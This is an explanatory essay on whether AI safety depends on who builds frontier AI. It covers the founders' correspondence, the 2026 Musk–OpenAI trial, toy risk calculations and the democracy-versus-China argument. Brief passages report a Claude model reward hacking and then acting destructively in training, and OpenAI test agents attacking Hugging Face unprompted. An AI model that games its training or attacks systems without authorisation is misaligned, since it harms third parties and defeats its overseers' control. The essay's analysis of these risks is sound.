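# Whether the safety of AI development depends on who develops it: the "right people" argument and its critics

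## What the dispute is about and how it began

The "right people" argument is the claim that a careful developer should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because otherwise a less careful one will build it first. Founders of several leading AI companies have made this argument, and governments make a version of it about rival states. The founders use it to explain why they are building a technology that they say could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder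 of loving robots as much as people* (2026). They hold that the world is still safer if they keep developing AI than if they stop. The dispute is over whether that is true and whether, if true, it would justify what they are doing.

### The technology and the danger

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. It matters who the developers are because training such a model takes so much computing hardware that only a handful of organizations can pay for it.

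Engineers at these companies adjust billions of numerical settings until a model's output scores well on examples and tests, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They only partly understand what the finished system has learned. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Nobody has yet shown an alignment method that works on systems much more capable than people.

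The founders worry about two kinds of catastrophe. The first is loss of control, in which a system acts on aims its developers never intended and people cannot stop it. This concern grows as systems become more capable, since almost any aim is easier to reach with money, computing power and no one able to switch the system off. The second is misuse, in which people use an obedient system to make a pathogen, attack computer networks or seize political power. Alignment alone does not prevent misuse, because a well-aligned system can still serve people who intend harm.

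In their letters, the founders mostly wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its more capable successors. If that process were fast, a developer with a lead of a few months might get so far ahead that no rival could catch up, and the outcome for everyone would depend on how careful that developer was. No one knows how fast it would be. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that human engineers would probably take the first steps beyond human level and that the machine would then be likely to improve itself. He thought this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible".

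### DeepMind

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers took AGI seriously. Legg took it seriously and was frightened of it. In the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of something like human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also feared that large companies or governments might one day secretly panic and start an arms race.

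Shortly before the founding, Legg had sketched a plan on his blog for a parent organization that would back several promising AGI teams while developing ideas about safety in the background. Once one team made serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible. This is an early version of the idea that a careful group should get ahead and then use its lead to work on safety.

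Hassabis wanted the world's best developers on a single team, modeled on the Manhattan Project, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. He distrusted competition between developers more than any particular rival. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made safety a formal condition of the sale. The terms ruled out weapons work and provided for an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). Safety was never Hassabis's only motive, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* quotes a passage in which he told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was to draw closer to "what might be called God".

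### OpenAI

Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, but lost to Google. In court twelve years later, he traced OpenAI to a 2015 conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk said Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, when Musk raised the risks, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life. This is Musk's own recollection, given in a lawsuit he brought. Emails from the time are better evidence, and they confirm that Google was the worry.

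Sam Altman and Musk first sought regulation. In March 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to sign a letter that he and Musk were drafting, which called on the US government to create an agency for AI safety. According to *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (Field, 2026), Nadella preferred federal research funding to oversight, and Altman promptly agreed to change the letter. On May 25 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that it was "probably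 worth a conversation".

Altman stated the "right people" argument in a couple of sentences. He asserted that AI was inevitable without giving a reason, and he did not say what Google would do wrong.

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology. He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern it. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a catalogue of the trial exhibits. In a November email that OpenAI has published on its website, Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise human safety. Musk suggested calling the lab "Freemind",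 to distinguish it from what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". A few months later he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI's founders worried chiefly that Hassabis might end up with too much power, and said much less about whether his engineers were careless. In January 2016, Hassabis wrote to Musk that OpenAI's enthusiasm for publishing its work openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded part of the point to his colleagues. If AI improved itself very quickly, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AGI drew near, although openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk replied,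 "Yup". Each side thought the other dangerous, but OpenAI's founders feared a monopoly, while Hassabis feared unrestricted access. The phrase "right people" is ambiguous because it can refer to care in avoiding accidents or to fitness to hold power, and a developer can have either quality without the other.

By 2017 the founders were using the argument against each other. They had decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted control of the company that would replace or accompany it. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Hassabis would create one, and that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk told them he had had enough. He left the board in February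 2018, convinced that OpenAI could not match Google, and turned to Tesla to do so instead.

A few weeks earlier, Brockman had argued that OpenAI should continue as it was. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote to Musk, adding that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. But in the same message he called for custom hardware, a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

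### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Former leaders of OpenAI (seven of them, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*) founded Anthropic in 2021 after a dispute with OpenAI's executives, whom they distrusted. They said they wanted to put safety first. Amodei has said the group believed that more computing power would keep making models better, but that making them bigger would not by itself make them safe. Anthropic has since argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei extended this argument in essays published in 2026. The reasoning is close to that of Altman's 2015 email, except that OpenAI is now one of the other developers.

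Musk returned to the field in March 2023, when he incorporated xAI. That same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said he wanted an AI that seeks truth above all. He reasoned that such a system would want to understand the universe and so would not want to destroy humans, who are an interesting part of it. By then his distrust had spread from Google to OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. The Verge reports that in May 2023 he texted Altman and others that he was worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". At the trial he told the jury that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI was "a very big danger for the whole world", according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026).

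Sutskever was the last of OpenAI's central founders to leave and start another AI company. In 2023 he gave OpenAI's board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the board removed Altman, who returned five days later. Sutskever left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their announcement promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. In it, they named no rival and said the company would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

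Former leaders of OpenAI founded three of these five companies, and OpenAI's own founders had set out to beat DeepMind. Some of these founders may have learned from the inside that their employer was careless and acted on it. But one would expect the same pattern if anyone could make the "right people" argument. Each founder could sincerely believe that their own group was the most careful, though they could not all have been right.

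### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026, and on May 18 the jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not weigh the dangers of AI; according to WSOC-TV, the judge made clear early on that she did not want them debated.

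Much of the founding correspondence had come out in 2024, through court filings and OpenAI's own posts. The trial revealed more, including the "Freemind" email and the name of the 2016 warning's author, Hassabis, which earlier copies had blacked out. Another exhibit is a February 2018 text to Musk from Shivon Zilis, an associate of his who later sat on OpenAI's board. She wrote that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do so in any meaningful way. The exchange is unusually frank in considering whether to hold DeepMind back, since most of the founders' plans were for overtaking it.

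The other new material was testimony under oath. Altman said that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI. He told the jury that "no matter how good their intents are, this needs a rigorous governance structure", as Japan Today's *Musk 'wanted 90%' of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* reports. He also recalled a "hair-raising moment" when the founders asked Musk what would happen to a company under his control after his death. Musk said he might pass it on to his children, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

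Witnesses also testified about who had been careful. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said that Musk's race against Google had led him to an "obviously unsafe and reckless" approach. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had approved skipping a safety review for one model. Achiam works for the company Musk was suing, and Murati had helped remove Altman in 2023, so neither was a neutral witness. Field concluded that almost nobody in the affair seemed worth trusting. The evidence shows that the founders stopped trusting one another, often within two years. Most of it concerns shares, titles and board seats, so it is weaker evidence of what any of them would do with a dangerous model.

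### Three claims in one

People who make the "right people" argument tend to run three claims together, and so do people who attack it.

One claim is that developers differ in how safe they are. This is a factual question about their tests, safeguards, security and conduct under pressure. The claim could be true of only some dangers. For example, a company might guard well against misuse but have no better idea than its rivals of how to keep control of a superintelligence.

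A stronger claim is that a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking part. The comparison here is with counterfactual risk, meaning the risk the world would face if that developer stayed out. Some invented numbers show how far this is from the claim about differences. Suppose that a careless developer working alone would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A careful rival enters, with a system that would carry a 10 percent chance, and has a 30 percent chance of finishing first. If only the first system matters and nothing else changes, the total risk falls:

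0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

Now let the competition make both of them hurry, so that each system becomes four points more dangerous:

0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 24% = 21%

The newcomer is still ten points safer than its rival, but the world is worse off than if it had not entered. Its entry could also lower the risk. If the newcomer's example brought the careless developer's risk down from 20 percent to 15, the total would fall to 13.5 percent. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only the first system matters. If both developers finish and each system can independently cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28 percent, because the careful developer's risk adds to the careless one's instead of replacing it.

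Investors who fear AI have also had to decide whether to fund the companies building it. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has argued that the company would otherwise have gotten the money from venture capitalists, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He still grants that it is fair to criticize people who fear AI and invest in it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist long concerned with AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, not wanting to signal approval of its plans or become involved in work that Dai believed raised the risk.

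The remaining claim is that a developer who lowers the total risk is entitled to take part for that reason. Safety data alone cannot establish this. In the first calculation above, the careful developer improves everyone's odds but also exposes everyone to a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, some of it from its own system. Whether it has the right to do so depends on consent, who can hold it to account, and whether anyone tried to reduce the risk by other means, such as the regulator that Altman and Musk proposed and then dropped. In his testimony about governance, Altman in effect admitted that good intentions do not give a developer that right. Yet his 2015 plan would have left the hard cases to five people he had picked himself.

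### The main camps

Some researchers, among them Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, deny that AI threatens human extinction, so they think no developer needs this excuse. Amodei and others at companies that put safety at the center of their public case argue that careful developers should work at the frontier, where they can study the strongest models and influence rivals and lawmakers. Officials and executives whose main fear is authoritarian governments say that democracies must build advanced AI first. Musk had raised the same worry about China with his co-founders in July 2017. Critics of racing reply that every careful entrant, from DeepMind on, has given the others a reason to hurry. A more pessimistic group believes that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so it hardly matters who builds it. Others object on democratic grounds that the public would bear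 the risk and has never agreed to it. Still others distrust the founders' motives altogether. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance group, said "It's power" to explain the companies' conduct.

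## The case for careful developers building at the frontier

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have stated the "right people" argument more fully than anyone else. Anthropic published the earliest long statement of it, *Core views on AI safety*, in March 2023, soon after it began offering its Claude models to outsiders. Amodei restated the case in three essays in 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* (January), *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November). Over those months he changed his mind about how far companies could slow AI down, though he wrote in November that his basic theory of how Anthropic does good was the same.

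Neither he nor the company sets the argument out step by step. It comes down to four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it.
3. Some developers are more careful than others.
4. A careful developer can change the outcome only from the frontier.

If all four premises are true, a careful developer that stays out prevents nothing, gives up its influence over the technology, and leaves the work to less careful people. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its decision to build "a calculated bet". "Bet" is a fair word, since each premise could turn out to be false.

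### The arithmetic

The argument is easiest to check as a sum. For each developer, take the chance that it is first to build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and multiply it by the chance of catastrophe if it is first. Then add up the results:

Total risk = Σ (chance of being first × chance of catastrophe if first)

Suppose there are two careless developers, each with an even chance of being first and each with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is:

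0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 30% = 30%

A careful developer now enters, and its system would carry a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. It takes a 40 percent chance of being first and leaves the other two to share the remaining 60:

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%

The figures of 15 and 30 percent come from a hypothetical in an online argument about whether Anthropic's staff are doing wrong, and nobody has measured either.

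This calculation depends on each premise. The chances of being first add up to 100 percent only if some developer is bound to be first. The two catastrophe figures differ only if care affects the risk and some developers are more careful than others. A developer far behind the frontier has no chance of being first, so its own low catastrophe figure doesn't affect the total.

The fall of six points is the newcomer's chance of being first (40 percent) multiplied by the gap between its risk and its rivals' (15 points). The size of the fall depends on whom the newcomer displaces. If it took its 40 percent entirely from another developer that was just as careful, the total risk would not change. When careful people leave one company to start another, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the company they leave may also become more dangerous. In the example, the gain disappears if the two careless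 developers' risk rises from 30 to 40 percent, whatever the cause.

Like the earlier example, the sum includes only the first system. Defenders of the argument usually expect the first developer to have a large say in what people first use the technology for, and in the rules and habits that develop around it, but not to keep a monopoly. That expectation is plausible, but much weaker than the assumption behind the sum.

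*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies developing AI. In the model, the chance of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI exceeds a safety threshold, regardless of which company built it, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Under these assumptions, a careful company is no safer than a careless one moving at the same speed. The "right people" argument therefore holds only if the risk depends on a developer's methods as well as its speed.

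### Whether it is coming anyway

In January Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and that the right combination of data and computation produces such AI almost spontaneously. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", he wrote. He thought the trillions of dollars a year at stake made restraint even harder, and he expected authoritarian countries to continue even if every democracy stopped.

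Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given a more political reason. He said at a summit in Paris that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He compared the problem to climate change. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for containing nothing enforceable.

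Karpf (2026) takes the opposite view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf argues that technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation can change which uses are profitable.

Both sides may be right, because Amodei's sentence is about one company at a time. Even if the departure of any one leading company would change little, AI might still arrive much later if they all stopped. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer, are a useful case. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to the middle of 2023. OpenAI released such a model in 2024, and its rivals soon had their own. Nobody knows how long the rivals would have taken without OpenAI's example.

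The length of that delay matters a great deal, but "nearly as fast" doesn't specify it, and Amodei offers no estimate. By September he was arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Staying out therefore has a benefit that the simple sum omits if one company's absence would delay the frontier by a year, but almost none if the delay would be two weeks.

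Dario Amodei's view on whether AI can be slowed changed a lot within the year. In January he thought that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", and he saw a path only to "a slight moderation". In September he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without halting it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right".

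In November, Amodei still held that a full stop was neither feasible nor desirable. But if the heads of the leading companies think they can slow down together, they partly control when powerful AI arrives. The weaker premise that no single company can prevent it still stands, and that may be enough for the "right people" argument.

### Whether care makes a difference

Amodei says he had to decide early in his career whether to work on AI at all. He thought the chance of disaster depended on how developers built it, though he recalls in his November essay that people imagined building it as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with fixed odds. In his view, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they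 can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

His January essay contains the better argument for this. He expected training to produce many smaller problems, each of which developers can deal with once they know about it. He rejected the theory that training inevitably produces machines that seek power, because real models are much stranger and less single-minded than the theory implies. In one example from Anthropic's own work, researchers trained Claude in environments where it could cheat, and told it not to. It cheated anyway, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad character. A developer that had not looked for this problem would have released the model with it, but the researchers fixed it by changing the instruction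 to invite cheating, so that cheating no longer broke a rule.

This is decent evidence that care matters for the models of 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't settle whether care will matter as much for superintelligence. On that question, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the risks are manageable without trying to show it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.

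Anthropic was more guarded in its 2023 statement. It described a range of scenarios, from optimistic ones in which existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient to pessimistic ones in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can avert it. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was true.

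The "right people" argument is strong only in the middle of that range. At the optimistic end careless developers are nearly as safe as careful ones, and at the pessimistic end careful developers are nearly as dangerous as careless ones, so in both cases it hardly matters who is first. Anthropic accepted most of this. It wrote that the stakes of anything it did would be much lower in an optimistic world, and that in a pessimistic one its job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques were failing and to sound the alarm. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. A developer could therefore keep building for years in the mistaken belief that its care made its systems much safer than a careless developer's.

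### Whether some developers take more of it

The leading developers agree that some developers are careless, but disagree about which ones. In 2022, Hassabis compared some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Amodei accused some companies of "a disturbing negligence" about models that sexualize children, and doubted that such companies would cope with the danger of losing control. Musk has mostly argued that whoever is ahead can't be trusted, and has said less about his own methods.

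Amodei reasonably infers how a company will handle future harms from how it handles present ones, since a company that neglects an obvious present harm will probably neglect a speculative future one. But a company can handle present harms well without knowing how to handle future ones. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he did not exempt his own. If he is right, the difference between the most and least careful developers may be smaller than the difference between 15 and 30 percent.

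A developer that took this premise seriously would also have to ask what to do if someone else were more careful. OpenAI gave one answer in its 2018 Charter, where it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In that calculation, a developer gives up nothing by stepping aside for an equally careful rival, and everyone gains if the remaining developers then feel less rushed.

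*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the promise. Altman wrote instead that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He added that key decisions about AI should not be left to the labs. This is a more modest view of what a careful company can achieve, and it requires less of OpenAI than the promise did.

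### Why from the frontier

The Charter also contains the plainest version of the remaining premise, that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI quoted the line in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general defending its corporate restructuring.

Most of the reasons Anthropic gave for building frontier models concern research. It expected many of the most serious dangers to arise only in systems near human level, and thought researchers could make little progress on them without access to such systems. Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help people judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how such methods change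 as models grow, because they are worried about models nobody has built yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably come only from work on large models.

The record since then gives this some support. Pachocki notes that progress on alignment has usually been hard to separate from progress in general. His examples are training from human feedback, which was key to the early AI assistants, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, which became possible only with reasoning models. Amodei makes the same point about the pause that Musk and others called for in 2023. He argues that the models of that time could not deceive or scheme in any significant way, and that studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

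These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to build them. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, can study a frontier model without building a competing one, and Amodei made them the first step of his plan for pacing. If every developer had to admit them, much of the research case for founding another careful developer would no longer apply. Anthropic's best reply is probably the practical one it made in 2023, that somebody also has to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly, which takes an organization that builds them. Such an organization also decides whether to hold its own models back, which an outsider can only recommend.

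A newer argument for building at the frontier is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against other people's AI, which will break into computer systems and perhaps help make pathogens. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Amodei agrees that well-made systems are likely to be among the best tools against carelessly built ones. Pachocki also says that defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness". This is a real danger, because every developer can say that its next model is for defense.

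One difficulty with this premise is that a developer whose influence depends on being at the frontier must do whatever is needed to stay there, and that keeps getting more dangerous. Pachocki's account of OpenAI illustrates this. Around 2017, he writes, OpenAI concluded that progress came from computing power and sought far more of it than it had planned to, believing this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence what AGI would do to the world. It now directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, again because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he says he does not think that greatly accelerating the field is the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

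### How a careful developer is supposed to change the others

In the argument so far, a careful developer helps only because it might be first. Amodei relies mainly on what he calls the race to the top, in which one developer's safety practices push competitors to match them. He wrote in November that he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could reduce the risk from everyone's models and leave the world safer than if the company did not exist.

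The simplest channel is publication. A company that publishes its safety methods and keeps its capability research to itself can make rivals safer without making them stronger. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, for this reason. Amodei reports that other companies have since adopted aspects of Constitutional AI. Andy Matuschak, in notes on the 2023 statement, asked why other labs would pay any attention to published safety work. One reason is that some of it makes products better. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, so rivals will copy the method that produces it. They have no such motive to copy a method that only costs money. Sharing methods also carries a risk, which Amodei points out in another context. When companies all use similar alignment techniques, those techniques may fail everywhere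 at once.

Amodei describes recruitment in more detail than the other ways Anthropic can influence its competitors. Good AI researchers can choose their employer, and many who joined Anthropic did so because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works quietly. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

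Pressure of this kind works best on practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can ask whether a company has a written safety policy but would struggle to find out how thoroughly it investigated an odd result in training. The standard example of a visible practice is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules that ties the safeguards the company must have in place to the capability of its models. Anthropic released the policy in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. It says that more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans by the Paris summit in February 2025. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but it does not prove that the other companies were following Anthropic or that their plans made anything safer.

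OpenAI claims a similar influence in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It writes that its pursuit of leadership can inspire other organizations to advance the mission, and that the "vibrant" competition in the field is partly due to its own progress. The results it lists include both safety work and commercial rivals to ChatGPT. A critic could use the same list as evidence that OpenAI started a race.

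Lawmakers are the last channel, and the only one that affects a developer who does not care what recruits or customers think. Amodei admits that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of losing control. "I believe the only solution is legislation", he wrote in January. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to be open about their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that already publishes its risk assessments can tell a legislature that such a rule is workable, and it is more believable than most lobbyists when it asks for a rule that will cost it money.

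A group may not have to build frontier AI to be heard. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In January, Amodei conceded that US policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic was asking for, so building at the frontier had not given the company much influence over US policy by then.

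### Leading without rushing

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them. He insists that it does not mean racing to build a safe system before someone else builds an unsafe one.

The sum makes the distinction clear. A developer that rushes is trying to raise its own chance of being first, which is how the careful newcomer brought the total down from 30 to 24 percent. A developer that leads by example is trying to lower its rivals' chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose that it has only a 10 percent chance of being first, but that its influence brings everyone else's risk down from 30 percent to 25:

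0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 25% = 24%

The total is the same, so a modest influence on everyone is worth as much here as a large chance of winning, and a developer can have that influence without trying to win. If the channels of influence Amodei describes work, this version of the argument is much more attractive than the one in Altman's 2015 email, which was only that someone other than Google should develop AI first.

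Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", so the two effects are hard to separate in practice. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Anthropic's position in 2023 was closer to that footnote. It argued that careful researchers must not fall far behind the frontier, which supports staying near the front but not obviously leading. The company had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, waiting to offer it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By September 2026, Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning.

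Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which induces others to do both. In his view, it could have raised their safety standards from second place. He also considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, in which case rivals who match them are still not safe.

There is little experimental evidence on how a careful leader affects its rivals, but one study gives cause for concern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a simplified game may behave differently from AI companies, but the result suggests that a leader's good example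 may encourage rivals to develop safely, while its lead may push them toward unsafe development.

Amodei answers that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", since the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the field or how much safer it has made it. Without both figures, nobody can say whether total risk has gone up or down. The benefit disappears in either version of the example if the extra speed makes every developer, including the careful one, six points more dangerous.

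### Where the objections fall

Critics of the argument attack different parts of it. Karpf, and others who think governments could stop or redirect the technology, deny that it is coming regardless. People who want democracies to build it first accept that premise and extend it from companies to states, arguing that if one country holds back, another will not. People who believe nobody can make superintelligence safe deny that the way developers build it changes the risk enough to matter. Others attack the premise about the frontier, arguing that joining a race makes it more dangerous. They can accept that some developers are more careful and still hold that each new one at the frontier makes the rest hurry.

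Critics have two doubts about the premise that some developers are more careful. The first is that the differences are small. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over what Coxon saw as its race with OpenAI, as saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". The second is that the companies are judging themselves and have a large financial stake in the answer, which also gives them a reason to believe that AI is inevitable.

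The objection from consent leaves all four premises standing. It concerns the step from "this lowers the risk" to "so we may do it".

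## The case that democracies must build it before authoritarian states

The "right people" argument is also made about countries. In this version, the wrong people are authoritarian governments, above all China's, which will take the lead if democracies slow down. Amodei made this case in a September 2026 CNN interview about his plan to slow the industry. Mint reported him as saying that if "we" went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", and the chance of things going wrong would again be very high.

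He and Hassabis had given the same reason in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, the two contemplated slowing AI down but said they could not because of "geopolitical adversaries". This concern is harder to answer than Altman's worry about Google in 2015, because a government can order all of its own companies to slow down at once, but not companies in another country.

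President Trump also wants to stay ahead of China, but he denies that AI is dangerous. In September he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone at a conference. Trump called the idea of robots taking over a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", The Indian Express reported. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned that nothing else will matter if China gets ahead. In Trump's view, a country risks little by hurrying. Amodei thinks that hurrying could cause a catastrophe, so he has to explain how democracies can stay ahead while being careful.

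### Two fears with different remedies

People who worry about Chinese AI may fear that China will build it carelessly and lose control of it, or build it well and use it to dominate others. In July 2026, during a dispute over Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei said his primary concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or "incredibly deep repression". He ranked misuse by others and failures of alignment second.

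A Chinese model that did exactly what the Communist Party asked would reassure someone who feared loss of control but alarm someone who feared domination. Helping Chinese developers with alignment might therefore reduce one danger and increase the other.

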